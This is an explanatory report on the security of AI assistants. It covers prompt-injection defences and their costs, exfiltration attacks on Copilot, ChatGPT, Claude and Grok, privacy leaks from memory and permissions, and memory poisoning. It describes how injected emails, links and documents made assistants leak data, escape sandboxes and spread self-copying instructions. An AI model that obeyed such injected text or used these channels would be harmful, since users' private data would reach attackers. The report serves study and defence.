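A filter that also sees the user's request and the company's policy avoids this problem, but the request may not show whether an instruction is an attack. If a user says "complete the to-do list in this file", anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and an assistant that carries it out is doing what the user asked. He and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from the intended scope of their defence, but include cases where the user hands over only part of the decision. For example, a user might ask the assistant to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's language can legitimately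 determine which of them gets the email, but nothing on the page should cause the assistant to email Carol.

A defence can reduce the risk of injection by ignoring anything that looks like an instruction, but this also discards text the user needs. Hermon and colleagues measured this loss by inserting questions into documents. In one task, the model had to list the universities in a text containing an inserted question about which state Stanford University is in. If the output contained "California", the model had answered the question. If Stanford appeared in the list, the model had treated the question as part of the text, and if Stanford was missing, the model had ignored it.

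Across 1,168 examples, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with public weights, obeyed the inserted text in 52.2% of cases and ignored it in 3.5%. A version trained with SecAlign to resist injection obeyed it in 0.7% and ignored it in 29.0%. None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences did well on both measures. The insertions were fixed in advance, so the figures don't show how well either version would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

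Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does in a given deployment. In the Llama comparison, SecAlign prevents 51.5 hijacks per 100 insertions and causes 25.5 extra omissions. If every insertion were an attack, SecAlign would be worth using as long as a hijack was more than about half as harmful as an omission. But most sentences that look like instructions are harmless. If only one in a thousand were an attack, and obeying the others did no harm, a hijack would have to be about 500 times as harmful as an omission for SecAlign to be worth using. A hijack could easily be that harmful in an assistant that can pay invoices, but probably not in one that only translates them.

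## How does private data get out of a deployed assistant?

An attacker who uses an injection to make an assistant search a mailbox must still get the results to a place the attacker can read. Any route data can take out of the assistant is an exit channel. In commercial products, researchers have demonstrated thefts through images and links that load automatically, approved services that relay requests, code sandboxes, background services that open files, web-fetch tools, and messages the assistant writes. The vendor had usually foreseen the danger and built a barrier, but the theft worked because the barrier relied on a false assumption. Documents the assistant writes can also spread an attack to other users.

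### Images and links that load by themselves

Assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. Markdown includes an image by giving its address, and the user's browser requests the image from there as soon as the answer appears. The address can include almost any text, and the server that receives the request can record it. An attacker can therefore inject an instruction to show an image from their own server with the stolen data in its address. If the assistant complies, the browser sends the data to the attacker while the user sees at most a broken picture.

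By early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had three barriers against data leaks. A classifier screened incoming content for injections. A second filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. The web page also had a Content Security Policy, which limited the domains from which the browser could load images. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security got past all three with one email.

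The classifier was meant to catch instructions to an AI. Aim's email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot, so the classifier let it through. The second filter recognised the usual notation for links and images but missed a less common notation with the same effect. The approved domains included SharePoint and Teams, Microsoft's file-sharing and workplace chat services, and each had a function that fetches content from an outside address on request. The SharePoint function worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams function required no action from the user. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

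EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only had to use the assistant as usual. The victim did not have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. Aim made retrieval more likely by writing a long email with many sections, each headed with a different workplace topic, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and each repeating the same instructions. If the search handles a long email in pieces, each section is another chance to match a question. This method requires no knowledge of the embedding model, unlike the optimised trigger strings that Chang, Bao and colleagues tested. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

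The instructions were for Copilot to provide the most sensitive information in its context and never cite the email. The attack could expose anything Copilot had loaded, including the chat history and whatever it had fetched from the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats.

Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft took nearly five months to fix it. Kundu's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* says that a fix was ready by April, but that engineers found further vulnerabilities in May and early attempts to block the attack's pathways failed. Ravia says customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. He calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, but Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* says the attack path had been public for almost a year.

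Images aren't the only display feature that can make a web request. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger sent data out through Copilot's preview of HTML, the language of web pages. Microsoft has since patched that too, under the identifier CVE-2026-24299. (CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

### Approved services that relay requests

A list of approved domains controls only which server receives the data first. Its designers assume that data sent to a trusted company's domain stays with that company. This was false for Microsoft Teams, which passed the request on to another server. It is also false for services that let anyone open an account and collect the data sent to it.

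Willison describes such a case in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data sent to it in an ordinary page request. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injected email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a similar gap in ChatGPT, which allowed a domain used by Microsoft's cloud storage. Rehberger opened a storage account there and used its logs to collect the data. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, left a domain on its list of approved domains after the registration expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data from Salesforce's agent.

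SearchLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Varonis disclosed in June 2026, again used a Microsoft service as the relay. A link to Copilot's enterprise search could include text for the search box, and Copilot treated this text as a prompt and followed it. According to *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), when a user clicked such a link, Copilot searched the user's mail and began writing an answer that contained an image whose address included the subject line of an email. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any HTML in the answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image.

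The image address pointed to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list. Bing can search the web for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its servers fetch that picture to do so. Here the picture's address led to the attacker's server, which logged the stolen subject line, including a security code in Taler's example.

The link was on a Microsoft domain, so Taler says ordinary phishing filters would not have stopped it. The link also put the attacker's text where the user's request would normally go. Training a model to distrust emails and web pages should be little help, because the text doesn't come from either.

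Varonis had first used a link of this kind against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. Varonis reported the attack in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Taler writes that the team was surprised that the technique worked in the enterprise product, which was supposed to have additional safeguards.

Varonis then found another such link, CoSnitch, by asking Copilot why it refused certain requests and using the explanations to work out what would succeed. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one click on the link could expose the user's Copilot chats and any connected Gmail, Google Drive or calendar. A related flaw let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026 as CVE-2026-24301. OECD's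 *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists both the consumer and the enterprise Copilot as affected, but UNU's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out* says the case concerns only the consumer product. The address in TechRadar's account is for the consumer product.

### Code sandboxes

Many assistants can write and run short programs, for example to build a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. If the sandbox has no internet connection, even malicious code should be unable to send data out.

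At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers at the security company Rubrik presented ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that escaped a sandbox with no internet connection. Fiehler (2026), in *Phantom Keystrokes*, says the attack began when an employee uploaded a Word document containing hidden instructions in white text on a white background. The assistant followed them and ran the attacker's code. The code gained extra privileges inside the sandbox, then used a flaw in the surrounding cloud software to reach the underlying server, which was connected to the internet.

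The attackers in EchoLeak and SearchLeak wrote their instructions in advance and waited for the result. ChatMate opened a two-way connection, so the attacker could type new prompts into the victim's session and read the answers. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* describes a demonstration in which the attacker asked for every document containing a password, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded file. Rubrik reported the flaw, CVE-2026-32193, in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April. Researcher Ori Lahav said the sandbox had a larger attack surface than it needed.

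Like any approved list, a sandbox that limits internet access to certain domains can leak data through a domain it allows. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. Willison reports that the company PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files to Anthropic's file service using an attacker's access key, which put them in the attacker's Anthropic account. Rehberger had already used the same service to steal a user's most recent conversation from Claude's code sandbox, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes.

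### Background services that open files

An assistant can leak private data by saving a file in the user's own storage, even if no outsider can read the file there. Cloud services often process saved files without anyone opening them, for instance to check them or prepare a preview. If the file contains an outside address and the background service visits it, the request includes whatever the assistant wrote into the address.

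This was one of three ways to get data out in ReLeak, a set of zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot published on 3 December 2026. The team behind ReLeak, now at Cato Networks, had also found EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers reproduced the attack with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the data could leak even after the chat had ended, so monitoring only the chat could miss it.

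The two other ReLeak attacks used routes that researchers had already exposed. One put confidential data in the address of an image and had Bing relay it, as in SearchLeak. (TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* names Teams as the relay, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico name Bing.) The other sent data straight from the code sandbox, although Microsoft said in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. TechRadar explains that programs in the sandbox followed settings that routed their traffic through an intermediary. The researchers had Copilot remove those settings, and because nothing else enforced the restriction, its code could then connect directly.

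All three attacks started with an email. Copilot's defences against injection had improved enough that it rejected a direct instruction, but it complied when the researchers presented the same instruction as a routine business requirement for completing the user's task.

In each enterprise Copilot case, the attacker could reach data through the victim's permissions. The cases differed in what the victim had to do.

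| Case | CVE number | What the user had to do | Exit | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Image relayed by Teams | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Click a link | Image relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
| ChatMate | CVE-2026-32193 | Upload a document | Server beneath the sandbox | April 2026 |
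| ReLeak, sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | Make a request that led Copilot to process the email | Direct connection from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | CVE-2026-124132 | The same | Background service that opened a saved file | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | CVE-2026-124115 | The same | Image relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

### Web-fetch tools

An assistant that can open web pages can make the request itself, without the user's browser. The security company Radware's ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT used Deep Research, an agent that browses the web on its own and can read a connected Gmail account. brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Shadow Leak shows how ChatGPT agents can exfiltrate Gmail data* (2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says OpenAI patched the flaw after Radware reported it in June 2025. The researchers warned that similar attacks could work on other services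 connected to Deep Research, such as Outlook and Dropbox.

One defence is to forbid the assistant from composing web addresses. It can then open only addresses already in its context, so it can't add stolen data to one. Anthropic built Claude's web-fetch tool this way, so it could open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already fetched. Willison tested the tool in September 2025 and concluded that it could not be used to leak data.

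In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a website could extract a user's private data from Claude. He built a site for an imaginary coffee shop that showed Claude, but not ordinary visitors, a message saying it had to identify its user by browsing an alphabetical directory. Each page had a link for every letter. Claude spelled out the user's details by following one link after another, and the server recorded the order. Willison (2026) reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way.

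The rule failed because choosing between fixed addresses also conveys information. If each page offers $k$ links and the assistant follows $n$ of them in turn, it can send any one of

$$k^n$$

different messages. With 26 links per page, eight requests are enough to distinguish about 209 billion eight-letter strings. This is slow for stealing a document but quick for a name or a short code. The post אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie* observes that Claude's tool could only request pages, not submit anything, and that the requests themselves carried the data.

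Radware had used the same trick against ChatGPT in ZombieAgent, which it published in January 2026. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to addresses. ZombieAgent got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character.

Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally. It removed Claude's ability to follow links from fetched pages, which blocks any directory of this kind, whatever story accompanies it. Other attacks have also targeted stored conversations. In Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*, an injection could make Claude summarise past chats into a profile of the user, even in a session with no connectors. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could expose chat history and memories to an attacker when the user just asked a question.

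In August 2026 the company Adversa AI published an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, that began when the user asked Grok to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted instructions, which would have looked like meaningless characters to a filter. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) explains that Grok decrypted them with its own code tool and could then mistake the result for trustworthy internal information. Grok then opened the attacker's address with the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and chat history attached.

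According to Cyber Security News, Adversa's attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, and decryption errors caused the failures. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Adversa reported the flaw on 3 June, but the attack still worked when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on 20 August.

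Adversa also tried encrypted instructions on Google's Gemini. They got Gemini to produce content that its safety filters normally block, but the data theft failed. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* quotes the researcher's explanation that Gemini's code tool can't reach outside websites. The technique could manipulate both models, but whether any data got out depended on what their tools could contact.

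### Messages and documents the assistant writes

Many assistants ask for approval before emailing an outsider, but Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. The inbox displayed images from outside websites, so an injection could make the agent write a message that leaked data through an image address when the user opened it. Willison (2026) adds that the leaked data could include download links that work without a login. An attacker could use such a link to fetch an entire file, which would not fit in an image address.

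A document an assistant writes can also spread the injection itself to other people. Greshake and colleagues showed this earlier with emails in a mock assistant, and Håkon Måløy demonstrated it with Copilot in Microsoft Word in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026).

Suppose an employee downloads a market analysis with hidden instructions and gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Copilot follows the instructions, changes some of the figures and copies the hidden text into the report. When a colleague later uses the shared report as a source for another one, Copilot follows the instructions again and copies them into the new document, without needing the original file. Because the colleague received the instructions in a genuine internal report, a defence that trusts internal documents would let them through.

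Software that copies itself from one system to another is called a worm. How far this one would spread depends on how often people reuse documents. Suppose Copilot users draw on each infected document to write an average of $n$ new ones, and the instructions copy themselves into each new document with probability $p$. Each infected document then infects $np$ others on average, so the number of infected documents grows while $np$ is above 1. If $p$ is 30%, $n$ must be more than 3.3. The worm wouldn't spread from old reports that nobody reuses, but a template used by a whole department could infect many documents.

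Måløy's demonstration made documents inaccurate by altering their figures. It did not send data to an attacker, although the same copying could in principle spread instructions to steal data.

Måløy reported the problem in March 2026. On 3 April Microsoft introduced a new editing feature that blocked his original wording, but on 9 April he got different instructions through. Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 on 14 July, and a day later Måløy reproduced the worm on GPT-5.6, the latest model available. The attack still worked when he published on 28 July, leaving out the exact instructions. He advises users to review source documents before giving them to Copilot and to check what it produces, but says customers cannot fully solve the problem themselves.

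### What the demonstrations prove

A working demonstration proves that a stranger's text could make a real product leak data at the time of the test. Vendors have generally confirmed the findings by patching the flaws, and Microsoft paid Rubrik $48,000 for ChatMate. It is much harder to tell how reliable the attacks were. Ravia and Taler give no success rates, and researchers tend to publish the attempts that worked. Cato, Varonis, Rubrik and Radware also sell security products, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger.

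The reports mostly say that nobody is known to have exploited these flaws, but some have better evidence for this than others. Ravia says Microsoft, which runs the service and can examine its logs, confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. Windows Central reports a similar indication from Microsoft about SearchLeak. For ReLeak, Cato said only that it was not aware of any affected customers, and an outside researcher has little chance of seeing someone else's attack. Victims would also find an attack hard to notice. EchoLeak kept Copilot from citing the malicious email, and ChatMate showed the victim a normal answer.

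Severity scores add less information than their precision suggests. Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale but gave it 6.5 out of 10, a medium score, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, a high score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) traces the difference to whether the attack needs action by the user. The CVSS formula bears this out. For a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over the internet without an account, and that exposes data without altering it, the formula reduces to

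$$\text{score} \approx 3.60 + 4.57\,U$$

rounded up to one decimal place. The value of $U$ is 0.62 if the user has to do something and 0.85 if not, which gives 6.5 and 7.5. Taler's account supports the lower score, since the victim had to click a link.

ChatMate's severity ratings also differ. Its finder called it critical in a post reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), but its CVSS score of 8.8 counts as high. If a model follows injected instructions only some of the time, CVSS can reflect that only through the choice between low and high attack complexity, so a score doesn't show how many emails an attacker would need to send before one works.

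CVE counts are also a poor measure of whether assistants are becoming less secure, because some of the increase in published flaws may come from more disclosure. Microsoft published three more Copilot flaws in May 2026, and Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) connects this to Microsoft's policy of disclosing cloud service flaws that customers don't need to patch.

### Did the patches close a channel or the cause?

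Ravia attributes EchoLeak to what he calls an LLM scope violation, a form of the confused-deputy problem in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. If Microsoft blocked the image notation Aim used, or the Teams function that relayed the images, scope violations would still be possible.

ReLeak is good evidence that the cause remained. Almost eighteen months after EchoLeak became public, the same team again used an email to make Copilot retrieve private data and send it out. The public record doesn't show exactly what Microsoft changed in response. When Cato published, only the sandbox flaw had a public CVE entry, and the other two were still reserved. The Word worm is more direct evidence, because its instructions still worked after Microsoft upgraded the model to try to stop it.

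Closing channels can still help. Gemini had no outside connection, which prevented the theft that worked on Grok, even though the encrypted instructions could manipulate Gemini in other ways. Some restrictions also block much more than others. A filter that removes one notation for images fails once someone finds another, while Anthropic's ban on following links from fetched pages covers every site built like Paul's. But a product with many features has many channels to close, and Cato's researchers warn that as Copilot gains more ways to act, its old weakness "gains more ways out". For instance, the background service in ReLeak became a channel because Copilot could create files.

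## Can an assistant leak private data when nobody attacks it?

Researchers often use contextual integrity to judge whether an assistant has leaked private data when nobody attacked it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out this theory of privacy in 2004. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) explains that a flow of information is wrong under the theory if it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Whether it does depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it and what norms govern their relationship.

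Suppose a user mentions their blood pressure medication while preparing for a doctor's appointment, and the assistant saves this to memory. A month later, the user asks it to email their manager to request Thursday morning off. The manager needs to know when the user will be away. If the email adds that the user is having their medication reviewed, the assistant has leaked a health detail, even though the email went to the right person and the manager may be entitled to see sick-leave records. The same sentence would be fine in an email to the doctor.

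Access controls can't prevent this, because they check who may see an item, not what it is for. Leaks without an attacker also come from overly broad file permissions, faults in the controls themselves, and staff who paste secrets into outside tools.

### Permissions that were already too broad

Copilot can only access data its user may view, but this helps only if those permissions are sensible. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites shared with the whole company, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and suggests she plan around losing her job in February.

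Before assistants, Brenda would have had to suspect that the file existed and look for it. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that companies' permission systems relied on this effort to deter curious staff. An assistant removes the effort, and its user doesn't have to be curious. Brenda only asked about her goals, and the assistant retrieved the file.

Brenda is fictional, and the evidence that such leaks happen is weaker than the evidence that they could. Bargury says Zenity has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to the wrong employees, but John's article gives no details, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents. Microsoft has less reason to exaggerate. It calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, and publishes a guide to cleaning up permissions. This is good evidence that excess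 permissions are common, but it doesn't establish how often Copilot has shown someone a file they shouldn't have seen.

### A fault in a control

Companies can also label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention rules that keep Copilot from using them. In early 2026 a code error made these rules fail, and Copilot Chat could summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, though not in their inboxes. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes a service notice (CW1226324) in which Microsoft said that Copilot Chat was incorrectly processing emails with a confidential label.

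TechRadar says the fault was first identified on 21 January, while Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* says it began that day. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. It has not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

Microsoft told Fox News that the user had written the emails, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, Copilot did not show one employee's mailbox to another. TechRadar adds that a sent message presumably includes the thread it replies to, so Copilot may also have read other people's words. But the rules exist to keep confidential text out of Copilot altogether, partly because a user might share a document that contains a summary, though neither outlet reports that this happened.

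Even when a rule of this kind works, it misses confidential items that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control to keep such items out of Copilot Cowork's answers, with release estimated for January 2027. The control would cover only items that the company's systems had already classified as sensitive.

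### Secrets pasted into unapproved tools

When an employee pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account, the employer's permissions and labels no longer apply to that copy. This breaks the norms under which the other party shared the contract, even if nobody at the chatbot company reads it. Separately, if the company trains on the text, a model might reproduce it later. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Samsung had banned staff from using generative AI tools on company devices after some staff put internal source code into ChatGPT.

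People outside these companies can't easily count such cases, and figures often come from firms that sell a remedy. For example, ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* cites a report by Netskope, which sells software for controlling what staff send to online services.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika stored from chats with fictional users. Some of these users pasted in text containing a phrase such as "remember" or "save this", as a forwarded email might. Compared with ordinary conversation, this increased the storage of sensitive details by 25% for Copilot, 15% for Claude and 10% for Gemini. On average, the memories that users could inspect contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the details,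 although far fewer. An employee who regrets pasting something may therefore be unable to remove it completely.

### Memories used in the wrong setting

The email to the manager is an example of a memory used in the wrong setting. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make this mistake. The researchers invented ten users, each with about 147 personal details and 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model received all of the user's details as memories and had to write a message to a named recipient. An average task needed about seven of the details, and about 84 were inappropriate to share. GPT-5 labelled the details as needed or inappropriate for each task by judging them from three attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

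In the researchers' examples, models disclosed a divorce case number to an HR benefits coordinator, a suspended nursing licence to a landlord, and a withheld bonus to an emergency room.

The main measure is the share of details that a model reveals in the wrong task at least once over several attempts. If a detail has probability $p$ of appearing wrongly in one attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ attempts is

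$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a detail has a $p$ = 5% chance of leaking in each attempt, the chance that it leaks at least once in five attempts is 23%. The reported rates are therefore much higher than the chance that any one message leaks a particular detail. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, which is about 14 details in 40 messages if nearly all of a user's 147 details count towards the total. When GPT-5 attempted each task five times, its rate reached 25.1%. Across the eight models, rates after five attempts per task ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B.

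These models are now old. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also argues that many of the memories in the data make sense only alongside others, and that much of the published data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some labels may be missing deliberately, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left a detail unlabelled when the three attitudes disagreed.

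*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder mistake, in which irrelevant memories affect an answer that only the user sees. It tested 18 models on 200 questions and counted a failure if at least one of three answers to a question used a memory inappropriately. The median model failed on 53% of the questions, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the 53% doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. When they swapped the memories at random between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models seem to fail mostly when a memory looks related to the question.

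An assistant can also accidentally combine harmless memories into a secret, as an attacker might do deliberately. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. If the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant could state that they are attending counselling there.

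Yang and colleagues built 288 such cases and used them to test six memory systems with a small Qwen model, which they told not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a leak only if the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received the full conversations. The model completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks, so a stronger one might behave quite differently. The cases still show why a filter that checks each memory as the assistant saves it isn't enough, because no single memory contains the secret.

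### Completing the task or withholding the detail

A model that shares nothing never leaks, so these tests also measure whether it shares what the task needs, which Mireshghallah and colleagues call completeness. GPT-4o leaked least but included only 44% of the necessary details, while Qwen-3 32B leaked most and included 58%. Stronger privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also leave out more of what the recipient needed.

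Removing memories before the model sees them has a similar drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories that were close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, the average failure rate on irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Having a separate model choose the memories worked better. Failures on irrelevant memories fell to 31%, while failures on helpful ones rose only from 19% to 27%.

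The pattern also appears in agents that do office work. *CI-Work*, a test of agents that search a company's internal data, found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%, and agents that did more of the task often committed more violations. Gupta and colleagues tested more recent models on 265 workplace decisions, such as assigning work or discharging a patient. In the simplest set-up, one agent received everyone's information and an instruction to put privacy first. It picked the facts it considered relevant, then used them to decide.

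| Model | Inappropriate details selected | Necessary details selected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 98.0% | 70.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% | 83.3% |

The first column counts a detail if the agent selected it in any of three runs, whether or not it reached the final answer. Among these five models, those that selected fewer inappropriate details also missed more of the necessary ones. The tasks don't require this trade-off, because Gupta and colleagues made sure each had a correct solution without any inappropriate detail. The three other models they tested selected more inappropriate details than any of these five, and missed more necessary ones than any of the five except Astra. The trade-off therefore reflects how well current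 models judge relevance, and better judgement could improve both figures.

GPT-5.6 Sol selected only 0.2% of the personal details that had nothing to do with the task. But it selected 42.9% of those that looked relevant and weren't, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the reason for a morning off. Mireshghallah and colleagues found something similar in GPT-5, which gave a financial aid office most of the financial details the office needed, along with others it didn't.

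Some researchers suspect that training for helpfulness is partly why assistants leak private data without being attacked, since a model can look helpful by sharing everything it knows. In a supporting example from *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned for helpfulness mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Filters that check the selected details can reduce leaks without retraining the model. The least costly one that Gupta and colleagues tried cut the rate of inappropriate details to about 6%, but it let through only 77.9% of the necessary ones. An organisation might accept that for emails to outsiders, which a person can complete before sending. It would be a poor choice for hospital discharges, where a missing fact could lead to the wrong decision.

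### Leaks between users

When several people use the same assistant, a detail can also reach the wrong colleague. Gupta and colleagues gave each member of a team their own agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and let the agents message one another. Depending on the strength of the privacy instruction, 14.9% to 28.0% of the details that a user shouldn't see reached that user's agent. When the agents also had private memories and a shared memory, the share rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%.

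Under the strictest instruction, the share of inappropriate details in the agents' messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, because agents could look things up in the shared memory without asking each other. A company that monitored only the messages would think privacy had improved, even though more details were reaching the wrong people through that memory.

Fixed permissions for each role may not be enough to prevent this. *GateMem* (2026), another test of shared memory, makes the right to see a detail depend on a person's role, their relationship to the case, the scope of their work and current circumstances. A receptionist who books a patient's appointments is connected to the case but may have no right to see the diagnosis. A shared project workspace raises the same difficulty if its assistant saves what one member says and uses it to answer another. People who share an account can't rely on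 deleting their chats either, because details remained after deletion in the tests by Jarin and colleagues.

All of this evidence on shared memory comes from invented scenarios, but real users' data has leaked to other users through a cache, a temporary store that lets software fetch data faster. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in the software that connected ChatGPT to its cache. If the software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it even if a different user had sent that request. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The language model played no part in this leak, so improving its judgement would not have prevented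 it.

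## How can an attacker poison what an assistant remembers or looks up?

Memory poisoning lets an injected instruction outlast the session in which the assistant read it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's brochure, and hidden text in the brochure makes the assistant save a note that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. The summary is accurate, and the user closes the chat. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to export some accounts, and it sends them to that address. The brochure is no longer in the context, and the note looks like any other record of the user's preferences.

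### How an assistant writes and reads memories

In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model saves a memory with a tool call, much as it would send an email. Other systems, such as the open-source Mem0, have a separate memory manager that selects what to keep from the conversation.

Assistants can read memories back in several ways. ChatGPT puts all of them in the context. Mem0 searches for the ones closest in meaning to the new request. A model can also pick out the relevant ones. Agents that work on a user's own computer often keep memories in plain text files and load some of these at the start of every session.

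Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe all these designs with two equations, one for writing and one for reading:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M}), \qquad y = G\big(U',\, R(U', \mathcal{M}')\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of stored memories, and $U$ is the user's request together with any document that comes with it. The writing mechanism $W$ adds new memories to give $\mathcal{M}'$. In a later session, $R$ selects memories for a new request $U'$, and the model $G$ produces the answer $y$ from the request and the selected memories. The attacker controls only the document in $U$. They can't see the stored memories and take no part in the later session.

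To succeed with a false memory $m$, the attacker needs the assistant to store it, so that $m \in W(U, \mathcal{M})$, and retrieve it later, so that $m \in R(U', \mathcal{M}')$. The model must then use $m$ to produce an answer or action that serves the attacker's goal and not the user's.

### From a document to an action

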